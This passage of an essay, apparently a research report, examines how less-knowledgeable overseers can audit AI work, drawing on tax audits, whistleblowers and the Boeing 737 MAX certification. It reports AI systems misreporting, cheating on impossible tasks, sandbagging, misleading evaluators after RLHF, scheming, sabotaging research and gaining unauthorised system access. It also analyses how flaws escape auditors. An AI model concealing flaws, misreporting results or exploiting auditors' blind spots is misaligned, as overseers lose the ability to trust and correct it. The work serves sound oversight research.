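*p*·(*d*₀ − *d*₁)·*F* > *k*

In the researchers' own version, the taxpayer dislikes risk and also chooses how much to hide, which makes the proofs longer. A shell company costs about the same whether it hides a small sum or a large one, so concealment appeals most to people with a lot to hide. The formula also implies that a higher audit rate makes concealment more attractive if concealment can defeat those audits.

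A taxpayer who would lose 1,000,000 if caught can pay 20,000 for concealment, which cuts the probability that an audit catches them from 0.9 to 0.1. At an audit rate of 2%, concealment saves 16,000 on average, which is less than its price, so the taxpayer doesn't buy it. At 5%, it saves 40,000 on average, so the taxpayer buys it. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 5% therefore lowers this taxpayer's overall chance of being caught from 1.8% to 0.5%.

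More than doubling the audits has cut the number of evaders caught by almost three-quarters. It has also deterred evasion slightly, because the taxpayer's expected cost of evading, including the shell company, has risen from 18,000 to 25,000. But the tax office sees only that its audits are finding less, and it could easily conclude that people have become more honest.

An AI agent that weighs benefits against drawbacks in this way might conceal flaws for the same reason. A similar pattern could arise without such reasoning. If a developer trains a model on auditors' verdicts, and the auditors consistently miss one kind of flaw, training will tend to favour work with that flaw over work with flaws the auditors notice.

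### Records that somebody else keeps

Tax offices collect most of what people owe even though their examiners miss so much, partly because they can often compare a return with someone else's records, which doesn't take a skilled examiner. According to GAO, taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when employers, banks and other third parties send the IRS substantial information about it, and about 55% when the IRS gets little or none.

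The records don't explain the whole difference. Employers also withhold tax from wages, and people who run their own businesses may differ from employees in other ways.

Independent records are plentiful for AI work. A developer can log every command an agent runs, which is more than any tax office knows about a taxpayer. In the overnight experiment, a clerk with the log could catch the agent if it falsely claimed to have tuned both recipes equally. But if the agent reported only that the new recipe was better, someone would still have to judge whether the comparison was fair.

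Records also lose their value if the audited party controls them. Partnerships and S corporations report each owner's share of the profits on a form called Schedule K-1. Guyton and colleagues point out that when a single owner runs the company, the form doesn't come from an independent party. A log that an AI agent can edit, or a summary it writes of its own run, has the same weakness.

### Specialists, and how to choose them

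An institution that lacks expertise can hire it. Company auditors routinely hire specialists because accounts contain numbers that accountants can't check alone, such as the cost of future pensions or the size of an oil field. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, sets rules for this in its standard AS 1210. The auditor must assess the specialist's knowledge, skill, ability and objectivity, and the two must agree on who will test the data, assumptions and methods. The auditor then evaluates whether the specialist's conclusions are consistent with the specialist's work and with the other evidence about the company.

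The auditing profession has long accepted that auditors will know less than some of the people whose work they rely on. An earlier version of the standard stated explicitly that auditors were not expected to have the expertise of someone trained in another profession. They needed only enough understanding to choose a suitable specialist, ask a sensible question and notice an answer that doesn't fit.

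Specialists are scarce, though, and an institution can lose them quickly. In January 2026, the IRS programme for very wealthy taxpayers had 27% fewer employees than before the previous year's cuts, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. KBIA's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that audits of partnerships, which need more expertise than most audits, fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025.

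An overseer of AI work can call in a human specialist wherever people still understand the subject well enough to judge the work. A statistician could have spotted the unfair comparison in minutes. Where no such person exists, the overseer might call in another AI system, but would then have to decide whether to believe that system.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who can't judge a subject directly can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about it. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree, what people who can appraise expertise think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

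A novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. Goldman thought the novice might still learn something by watching two experts argue. If one keeps answering objections and the other keeps ignoring them, that is weak evidence that the first knows more. It is weak because a fluent speaker can give the same impression without knowing more, and language models produce fluent text easily.

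Counting how many experts agree can also mislead. Goldman argued that an extra supporter adds no evidence if they would have agreed with the first expert whether or not the claim was true. Ten followers who repeat a guru's opinion provide no more evidence than the guru alone. This matters for AI because a developer can have ten copies of one model check a piece of work in a few minutes, and all ten may miss an error if they share the blind spot that produced it.

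A novice who relies on credentials or appraisals is trusting the judgment of whoever grants them. A medical degree is useful evidence because competent doctors set the examinations. The nearest AI equivalent is a benchmark result or an outside evaluation, which works as long as the evaluators could tell good answers from bad ones. An expert's interests are easier for a novice to assess. Anyone can understand that a consultant earns more if the client buys the product. An AI agent's interests are harder to identify, although an overseer can at least find out what its developer rewarded it for in training.

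Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can't check the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens. After enough correct predictions, the novice has good reason to trust the next one. AI systems can build such records much faster than people, since they can answer thousands of questions that can soon be checked. The record is less helpful if the next question is of a different kind, or if the developer has since replaced the model.

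### Outcomes, liability and whistleblowers

Later events can also expose misreports. With the earlier gain of 100 and loss of 5,000, the deterrence condition holds without any audits if later events reveal one misreport in fifty and the penalty still applies.

Builders work under this kind of pressure, because even a homeowner who knows nothing about roofing will notice a leak. Much AI-written code is similar, because users complain when it breaks. Outcomes help less when they take years to arrive, when nobody can trace them to a particular piece of work, or when the work was meant to prevent something rare. A safety assessment that wrongly calls a system harmless may look correct until the system causes harm.

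Liability makes someone pay for harmful outcomes. A patient can't supervise a surgeon, but can sue afterwards, and a court can then hear from other surgeons. This gives the better-informed party a reason to be careful without anyone checking each operation. It still depends on experts, but only in the few cases that go wrong. An AI agent has no assets to seize, so liability would have to fall on the company that built or used it. That would give the company a reason to find better auditors, though it wouldn't help the company find them. Liability also works poorly for harms larger than the company could pay for.

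Whistleblowers give auditors both competence and access, because they work inside the organisation and understand what it does. Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker at UBS in Switzerland, told US authorities how the bank helped Americans hide money. In 2009 UBS paid $780 million and handed over client names, a result that depended very little on making examiners better at reading tax returns. The IRS later paid Birkenfeld a reward of $104 million.

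The case isn't an isolated one. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed more cases than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, did. Employees were especially important in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers.

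Employees of an AI company can report on the company in the same way. However, an agent that works alone through the night has no human colleagues who saw what it did. Other AI agents might have seen it, but we can't infer from the evidence about human employees whether those agents would report it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators sometimes rely on experts employed by the firm they regulate. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft, it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that the design meets the safety rules. It does this because manufacturers employ far more engineers than the FAA and know their own designs best. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees.

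Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated how the aircraft had passed certification and published their final report in September 2020.

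The investigators found much that Boeing hadn't told the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because presenting it as a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, letting it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and key FAA officials did not know. The investigators also found several cases in which employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of safety concerns and didn't pass them on.

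This looks mostly like withheld information. The strongest evidence that the FAA was competent to recognize the danger comes from December 2018, a few weeks after the first crash. Once its staff had the accident data, they estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed three months later.

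That decision points to a third kind of failure, which DeAngelo's formula treats separately from failing to discover a problem. The FAA had found the problem but did not act on it strongly enough. House investigators described something similar elsewhere in the programme, where FAA specialists objected to how the rudder cables were protected and their managers sided with Boeing.

The FAA's limited knowledge still played some part. In 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries reviewed the certification and concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's proposals independently. An engineer who knows a system well is more likely to ask what happens if its only sensor fails, and to insist on an answer. The FAA left most of the detailed work to Boeing, so Boeing also decided which questions came up. A better-staffed FAA would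 have had more chances to ask the right question, though it's hard to know whether it would have done so.

A company takes the same risk when it lets an AI agent choose which results its reviewers see. The reviewers may be able to judge an experiment the agent leaves out, but they may never learn that it took place.

### What an institution needs instead of an equal

Human auditors often know less than the people they audit, and many miss most of what there is to find. Self-reporting can still work without an equally knowledgeable auditor in every audit. It tends to work where the institution has independent evidence or can call on someone more competent when needed.

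The overseer doesn't need a specialist very often. Suppose ordinary auditors catch 10% of misreports, and a specialist who catches 90% takes over one audit in twenty, chosen at random. The average detection probability, *d*, rises from 10% to 14%. If the AI gains 100 from misreporting and loses 5,000 if caught, the required audit rate falls from 20% to about 14%. If ordinary auditors can't detect a certain flaw, the specialist alone raises *d* from zero to 4.5%. The overseer would then have to audit about 44% of reports, which is a lot, but no audit rate would be enough without the specialist.

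A specialist may help even more by re-examining a random sample of work that ordinary auditors have already passed, which can show the overseer how much those auditors miss. The IRS has never had this check on its random audits, so it has to infer the income its examiners miss from differences between them. An AI developer could start collecting this evidence now for any kind of work that at least a few people can still judge.

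When an institution has neither, as with offshore accounts, its audits can find almost nothing. The evasion was eventually exposed by information from outside the audit, including bank records, an insider's testimony and the confessions of people who expected those records to name them. This could work because somebody's files already contained the truth in a form that an ordinary investigator could read. When no person understands an AI agent's work, even a complete record of what the agent did may not let anyone tell whether its conclusion is right.

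## What fails when the work is beyond the overseer

An auditor can have the complete record of an agent's work and still approve a false report. The remedy depends on why the auditor missed the error.

### Three grades of undetected error

Suppose an auditor approves the overnight experiment, even though the agent tried twenty settings for the new training recipe and only one for the old. An experienced AI researcher might overlook this uneven comparison when skimming the logs between meetings, but would have found it without help given another hour.

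A programmer who has never run such an experiment could study the logs for a week, see both numbers and still miss the error. But once a colleague points out that the old recipe got only one try, the programmer will see why the comparison was unfair. The error is recognisable to this auditor, which means they wouldn't find it themselves but can confirm it when someone shows it to them.

Suppose the agent defends the comparison with a new statistical argument that nobody on the team can follow. A critic says one step is invalid, and the agent says it is valid. The auditor can't tell who is right, and so can't recognise the error even when the critic points it out, though a statistician might.

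An overseer can catch overlooked errors by giving the auditor more time, and can add a person or an AI system to point out errors the auditor would recognise once shown. If the auditor wouldn't recognise an error even then, the overseer needs a different auditor or a check that doesn't rely on the auditor's judgment, such as a program that verifies a formal proof.

Suppose auditors expose 30 out of 100 false reports in a normal audit, so the detection probability *d* is 0.3. With unlimited time, they would also find the errors in another 25, raising *d* to 0.55. A critic who pointed out every flaw would help them recognise the errors in 30 more, raising *d* to 0.85. They would not recognise the errors in the last 15 even when shown them. The critic might still persuade them to condemn those reports, but a critic who attacked sound work would be just as persuasive. The false-alarm rate *a*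 would then rise along with *d*, and deterrence would be no stronger.

An overseer can find out which grade a known error belongs to by giving the work to fresh auditors, first with more time and then with the flaw pointed out. Some auditors should also get sound work with a made-up flaw pointed out. If they accept made-up flaws as readily as real ones, they can't tell the two apart.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, but it had overlooked a fourth. It had found the three with an AI-driven search of about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. The fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic then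 scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe. A wider search was a sensible remedy because the fourth incident was easy to recognise once someone looked at the right transcripts.

The grade of an error can change even if the AI stays the same. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish the understanding that oversight needs from resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. They warn that researchers who hand their work to agents could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite some evidence of this from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging, and on average they weren't significantly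 faster.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons why oversight could get easier. AI agents leave much fuller records than human researchers do, and a developer can monitor them constantly, which human researchers would not tolerate. Fuller records should help most with overlooked errors, and perhaps with recognisable ones if better tools can find them.

### Lies and mistakes

An agent that says its tests pass when they fail is lying if it knows they fail, and mistaken if it misread the output and believes its own report. Both can do the same damage, but penalties deter only lying.

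If 10% of reports are false, and four in ten of those are lies, perfect deterrence still leaves 6% of reports false. (A penalty may also make an honest reporter check more carefully, which would prevent the mistakes that the reporter is able to find.)

Mistakes also make it harder to deter lies. Let *e* be the chance that an honest report is mistaken, and suppose the overseer punishes every false report alike. An honest reporter then pays for mistakes as well as for false alarms, so honesty has less of an advantage over lying. The deterrence condition becomes

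*p*·(1 − *e*)·(*d* − *a*)·*F* ≥ *g*

With a gain of 100, a loss of 5,000, *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1, the overseer had to audit 5% of reports. If half of all honest reports are mistaken, the required audit rate doubles to 10%. On very hard tasks, where even an honest agent is usually wrong, the overseer may have to audit almost every report.

The overseer could avoid this by punishing only the lies, which is sometimes possible with current models. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) notes that models often state a bad intention in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. An auditor who can't follow the work can still read a sentence in which the agent plans to fake a result. An agent that makes a sincere mistake writes no such sentence, because it doesn't know it is wrong.

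Developers have also found lies by setting impossible tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. An auditor needs almost no competence to expose these lies, since any claim of success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues think such behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder, so the rates on ordinary tasks may have been much lower. Both models have since been superseded.

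Penalties work differently in training. When a developer gives a model low marks for false reports, the marks change how the model behaves even if it never weighs the risk of getting caught. Training can therefore reduce mistakes as well as lies, but only if the grader can tell which reports are false.

### Why the errors that remain are hard to see

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. They argue that even if the agents don't sabotage this research, the agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

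Their argument rests on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. People can reliably say whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is difficult to define exactly what a bus is. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps when their errors are random, but if they all lean the same way, it only makes everyone more confident in the wrong answer.

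Physicists recover from shared errors because later experiments expose them. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

Bowkis and colleagues think safety researchers can't check their conclusions by having a developer release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it causes a disaster. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it reveals about behaviour in situations they can't safely test. If they are too optimistic, the developer may release the system before anyone discovers the error.

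Routine work requires similar judgments. An agent that builds a test for harmful behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the tested model does. Together, these decisions determine what a clean result means, even though each may look like a technical detail.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers would find errors harder to spot in AI research than in human research. One is that developers train models on human approval. Reviewers mark down the errors they notice, so training makes those errors rarer. It doesn't reduce the errors that reviewers miss, and it can make such an error more common if the error makes the work look more impressive, as an unfair comparison often does.

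Suppose a batch has 800 reports with an obvious flaw, which auditors catch 90% of the time, and 200 with a subtle one, which they catch 5% of the time. Training then removes 95% of the obvious flaws. The table shows what happens if the subtle flaws stay as common as before and if they double.

| | False reports | Caught in audits | Missed | Detection probability *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 730 | 270 | 0.73 |
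| After training, subtle flaws unchanged | 240 | 46 | 194 | 0.19 |
| After training, subtle flaws doubled | 440 | 56 | 384 | 0.13 |

If the number of subtle flaws stays the same, the work has improved, although the auditors catch a much smaller share of what is wrong. If it doubles, the auditors see the number of flaws they catch fall by 92%, while the number they miss grows by 42%. The auditors are as skilled as before, and no agent has lied. An overseer who measured *d* before training and kept using the old figure would be far too confident.

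In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues used human approval to train models on question-answering and programming tasks. The models became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The evaluators had only a few minutes per answer, so they might have recognised the errors with more time.

The problem has persisted as models have become more capable. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He said that penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. A model that learns to report whatever its auditor would believe is an extreme version of the same problem.

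Another reason is that AI mistakes may not look like human ones. Experienced reviewers look where people tend to go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for hidden disloyalty and saves it under a file name that reveals its purpose. The model under test can read the name and behave well during the test. Few human researchers would make this mistake, so few reviewers would check for it, but anyone would recognise the problem once they saw it. Models can also pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a test, and a reviewer might not be able to tell whether such a clue had changed the model's behaviour.

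AI agents are also more alike than human researchers are. Copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers that training has set), and different models may share training data. Their verdicts are therefore not independent. For the average of *n* verdicts, when every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, the number of independent verdicts that would be equally precise is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*ρ*)

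With a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are worth about 1.8 independent reviewers, and a million copies are worth two.

Shared errors can be easier to correct than independent ones, but only if the auditor can recognise them. If a thousand agents make the same mistake, an auditor who finds it once may be able to correct it in all of them. An auditor who finds one human researcher's mistake learns less about other researchers' mistakes.

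Some research may rest on arguments that no human can follow. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen with methods for controlling AI much more capable than people, if those methods depend on concepts that humans don't have. No human auditor could recognise an error in such an argument. This part of their case is about future systems, whereas training on approval and shared errors are already concerns with existing ones.

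### When every finding is correct

An auditor could check every paper behind a safety assessment, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still approve a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, an error in that theory could undermine them all.

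Suppose that, before any research, there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming. Researchers then run ten studies, each with a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. If all ten results are reassuring, someone who treats the studies as independent will conclude that the chance of scheming is about one in 530,000.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming model would pass each study as easily as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 1.1%. An eleventh study of the same kind would cut the first estimate to a third but leave this one almost unchanged. Testing the theory would be much more useful. If researchers could reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.1%.

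Random audits of the ten papers wouldn't reveal this error, because it isn't in any one of them. Each paper may state the shared assumption openly, but somebody still has to notice that all ten depend on it and judge how likely it is to be true.

Safety assessments already combine evidence in this way. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. (Misalignment means a model's aims or behaviour differ from what its developer intended.) Anthropic bases this claim on four arguments. Taken alone, two support only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they may well justify the stronger claim, but that depends on how independent they are. One draws on experience with earlier models and another on an assessment of the current ones. If the tests Anthropic used on both have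 the same blind spot, the two arguments together provide less evidence than they seem to.

Overseers could limit the problem by asking an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the overseers would then have to trust the agent's choice. They see more promise in methods that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, which engineers already use to argue that a system is safe. But such a map can include only the connections that someone has noticed.

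Human researchers also have this problem because they share assumptions, as the history of the aether shows. Bowkis and colleagues argue that we should expect it to be worse with AI agents because the agents are so similar and produce so much, but they don't measure this.

### What auditors found in 2026

The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from auditors who could judge the work, so it shows more about how good AI research is than about what happens when nobody can check it.

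In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used auditors who knew the subject unusually well. The team took one research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model and further credit for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

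The agents handled all the engineering but drew poor conclusions. In one project, the agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect a change in the data. When these failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the project's paper, called this "a huge leap".

The agents' AI reviewers were more lenient than the authors, mostly returning a "weak reject". One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The AI reviews raised many of the authors' main objections but listed them alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers more convincing. Subordinate agents made up or misstated results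 five times, but the agent in charge caught all five before the final draft.

The agents mostly made errors of judgment, and the auditors understood the question well enough to recognise them. But the reviewers had only two papers to assess, knew that an AI had written them, and had their own answers to compare them with.

Ordinary reviewers might not have done so well. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. A developer who relied on reviewers like these would get inconsistent verdicts even on familiar subjects.

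In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026), human auditors did little better than chance at telling deliberately corrupted research from honest research. Their AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best AI models probably did somewhat better.

An agent may also do poor work without saying so. Shenoy and colleagues cite OpenAI's report of signs of this covert underperformance in some models. A single failure is weak evidence of it. Suppose a model completes 16% of very hard items when it tries and 10% when it holds back. An overseer would need roughly 500 independent items in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the overseer can grade the items, running this test takes effort but no unusual competence. For fuzzy research with no agreed way to grade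 it, detecting a similar drop in quality could require competence the overseer lacks.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* comes closer to showing a competence gap. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But Anthropic acknowledges in the section's limitations that it may be underestimating both these capabilities and how often its models know they are being tested. An auditor can't settle these doubts by reading the report more closely.

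Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR and described their review as relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted the text, though it redacted nothing. It gave METR much more internal data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). There, METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. The two reviews addressed different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access helped.

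More access would probably not have settled the question about misalignment. A reviewer with every internal document would still have to judge how the models would behave in untested situations, and no one yet has a reliable way to do that. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the company's assessment, but readers would need some reason to trust Claude's judgment on this question.

### Refusing work that nobody understands

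One reply is that people should not accept work that no human understands. The overseer would then only need to notice that nobody could explain the work, rather than find its errors.

Bodkin and colleagues defend a version of this rule for AI research. They start from a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They argue that approval means nothing if the people giving it don't understand what they are approving.

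Taken literally, the rule would forbid too much. It would rule out large AI models, even those whose code was written entirely by people, because nobody fully understands why they behave as they do. It would also rule out a theorem whose proof a program has verified but no mathematician can follow, although there is good reason to believe it. Understanding a piece of work also doesn't make it correct. Physicists who believed in the aether could explain the theory well, but it was wrong.

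The rule is also hard to enforce, because people can think they understand something when they don't. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it. The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to learn the answers. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam. The team may use AI tools to find and display the work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

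The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and how they made their decisions. They also need to know the results well and how they analysed them. They don't have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone responsible can answer each important question.

A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. If it fails, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals face no punishment, because the auditors want them to admit what they don't know.

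In the overnight experiment, the auditors would ask the researcher who accepted the result how the agent had compared the two recipes. A researcher who had read only the summary might not know that the old recipe got a single try, and the team could fail. But a researcher who knew this and thought the comparison was fair could pass, because the proposed grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgment as failures of comprehension. Under those rules, the auditors should still mention such errors in their recommendations.

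Comprehension audits therefore restore some of the logic of random audits by applying it to people. A human expert can often tell whether another person has understood a piece of work, and a team that might be questioned about its work has a reason to study it. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automated advice.

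Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to have the same technical qualifications as experts in the subject, since a less qualified auditor could mistake a fluent explanation for a correct one. If no available expert can understand the work, the team should fail the audit, and the work stays out of use until someone understands it.

When Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, no AI developer had tried them. The researchers estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, which a large AI company could easily manage.

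The larger loss is the work the company couldn't use. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. If a researcher needed half an hour to understand an hour of agent work well enough to approve it, a researcher who did nothing else could cover only two of those 3.1 workdays, and about a third of the agents' output would have to wait. If the agents became twice as productive and the researcher understood their work no faster, the share left waiting would rise to about two-thirds.

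This probably overstates the loss, because agents produce many failed experiments that nobody needs to understand in depth, and they could also learn to explain their work better. But a company that follows the rule gives up more as agents become more productive, and it may fall behind competitors that don't follow it. Bodkin and colleagues see a risk that this competitive pressure will weaken the audits. They think developers have their own reasons to keep understanding their work, but that outside rules binding every developer would be the strongest safeguard.

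## Spot checks: when a weaker checker can catch a stronger worker

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so for some work it is too strict to assume, as comprehension audits do, that somebody has to understand the work before anyone can rely on it. Few people can work out in their heads which two numbers multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 times 97 does. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a couple of minutes. If most AI work were like this, auditors who know far less than the AI could still have a high detection probability *d*.

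Sudoku is easy to check because its rules define a correct grid exactly and the checker has time to look at every row, column and box. Many pieces of work are too long to check in full, so the checker has to sample. Whether sampling catches an error depends on how many places the error shows up in.

### Freivalds' test

Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the product as *C*. Calculating each of *C*'s million entries the usual way takes 1,000 multiplications, so redoing the work takes a billion.

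In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check that takes much less computation. The checker makes a column *r* of 1,000 numbers, tossing a coin to decide whether each is 0 or 1. The checker then multiplies *B* by *r* and *A* by the result, and separately multiplies *C* by *r*. If *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, then *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr* for every *r*, so if the two results differ, *C* is wrong.

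This also works for tiny tables. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI reports 51 in place of 50. There are four possible columns *r*:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
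| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

The chance of missing an error is at most one half. Let *D* = *AB* − *C* be the table of errors. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry *w*. The test misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero, including the one for the row that contains *w*. That entry is the sum of the numbers in the row, each multiplied by the matching number in *r*. Suppose the checker has tossed every coin except the one that goes with *w*. The rest of the sum is then a fixed number *s*, so the total is *s* if the last coin gives 0 and *s* + *w* if it gives 1. These totals differ, so at most one is zero, and the last toss exposes the error at least half the time.

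If the checker repeats the test with 20 fresh columns, the chance of missing an error every time is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. The 20 trials take at most 60 million multiplications, which is 6% of the work of redoing the product. For tables ten times as wide, the trials take 0.6%.

A correct product always passes, so the false-alarm rate *a* is zero. The checker doesn't need to know how the AI did the multiplication. The guarantee also covers errors the AI chose to fool the test, provided it has to hand over *C* before the checker tosses the coins. An AI that knew *r* in advance could easily make a false table that passes.

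### Why sampling ordinary work finds less

The same checker could instead use 60 million multiplications to recalculate 60,000 of the million entries of *C*, chosen at random. If one entry is wrong, the chance of finding it is 6%, compared with more than 99.9999% for Freivalds' test with the same number of multiplications. Each of Freivalds' trials mixes all the entries together, so a single wrong entry shows up in at least half of the possible trials, whereas recalculating an entry checks only that entry.

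Spot-checking ordinary work is usually like recalculating individual entries, in that each check covers only one step. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 20 random steps finds it 2% of the time. A 99% chance of finding it requires checking 990 steps. If ten steps are false, 20 checks find at least one about 18% of the time. Spot checks are therefore better at exposing generally careless work than a single false step, which can be enough to invalidate the conclusion.

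Auditors can catch more errors by choosing which claims to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When the reviewer could look up only one figure, it caught 32% of the planted errors. A random choice would have picked a line that revealed the error 15% of the time. With three lookups the reviewer caught 48%, and with nine it caught them all. But choosing well takes some knowledge of where errors tend to be, and a worker who knows the auditor's habits can put errors elsewhere.

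### Making a false claim show up everywhere

Around 1990, computer scientists worked out how to give long calculations and proofs the property that makes Freivalds' test so effective. They mainly used polynomials, which are formulas built from whole-number powers of variables.

Two different straight lines cross at most once. If a worker claims the wrong line and the checker compares it with the true one at one of a million points, chosen at random, the two will differ unless the checker happens to pick the crossing. Two different polynomial curves of degree 999 or less can cross more often, but at most 999 times. Exactly one such curve fits any list of 1,000 numbers, so if the worker writes out the curve's values at a million points, changing one number in the list changes at least 999,001 of those values.

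An *interactive proof* uses this in a conversation. A weak checker puts random questions to a strong worker, and each answer commits the worker to something easier to check. As a small example, take the formula

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 3*x* + *y* + 2*xy*

and add up its values for the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. The total is 0 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, but the worker claims that it is 12.

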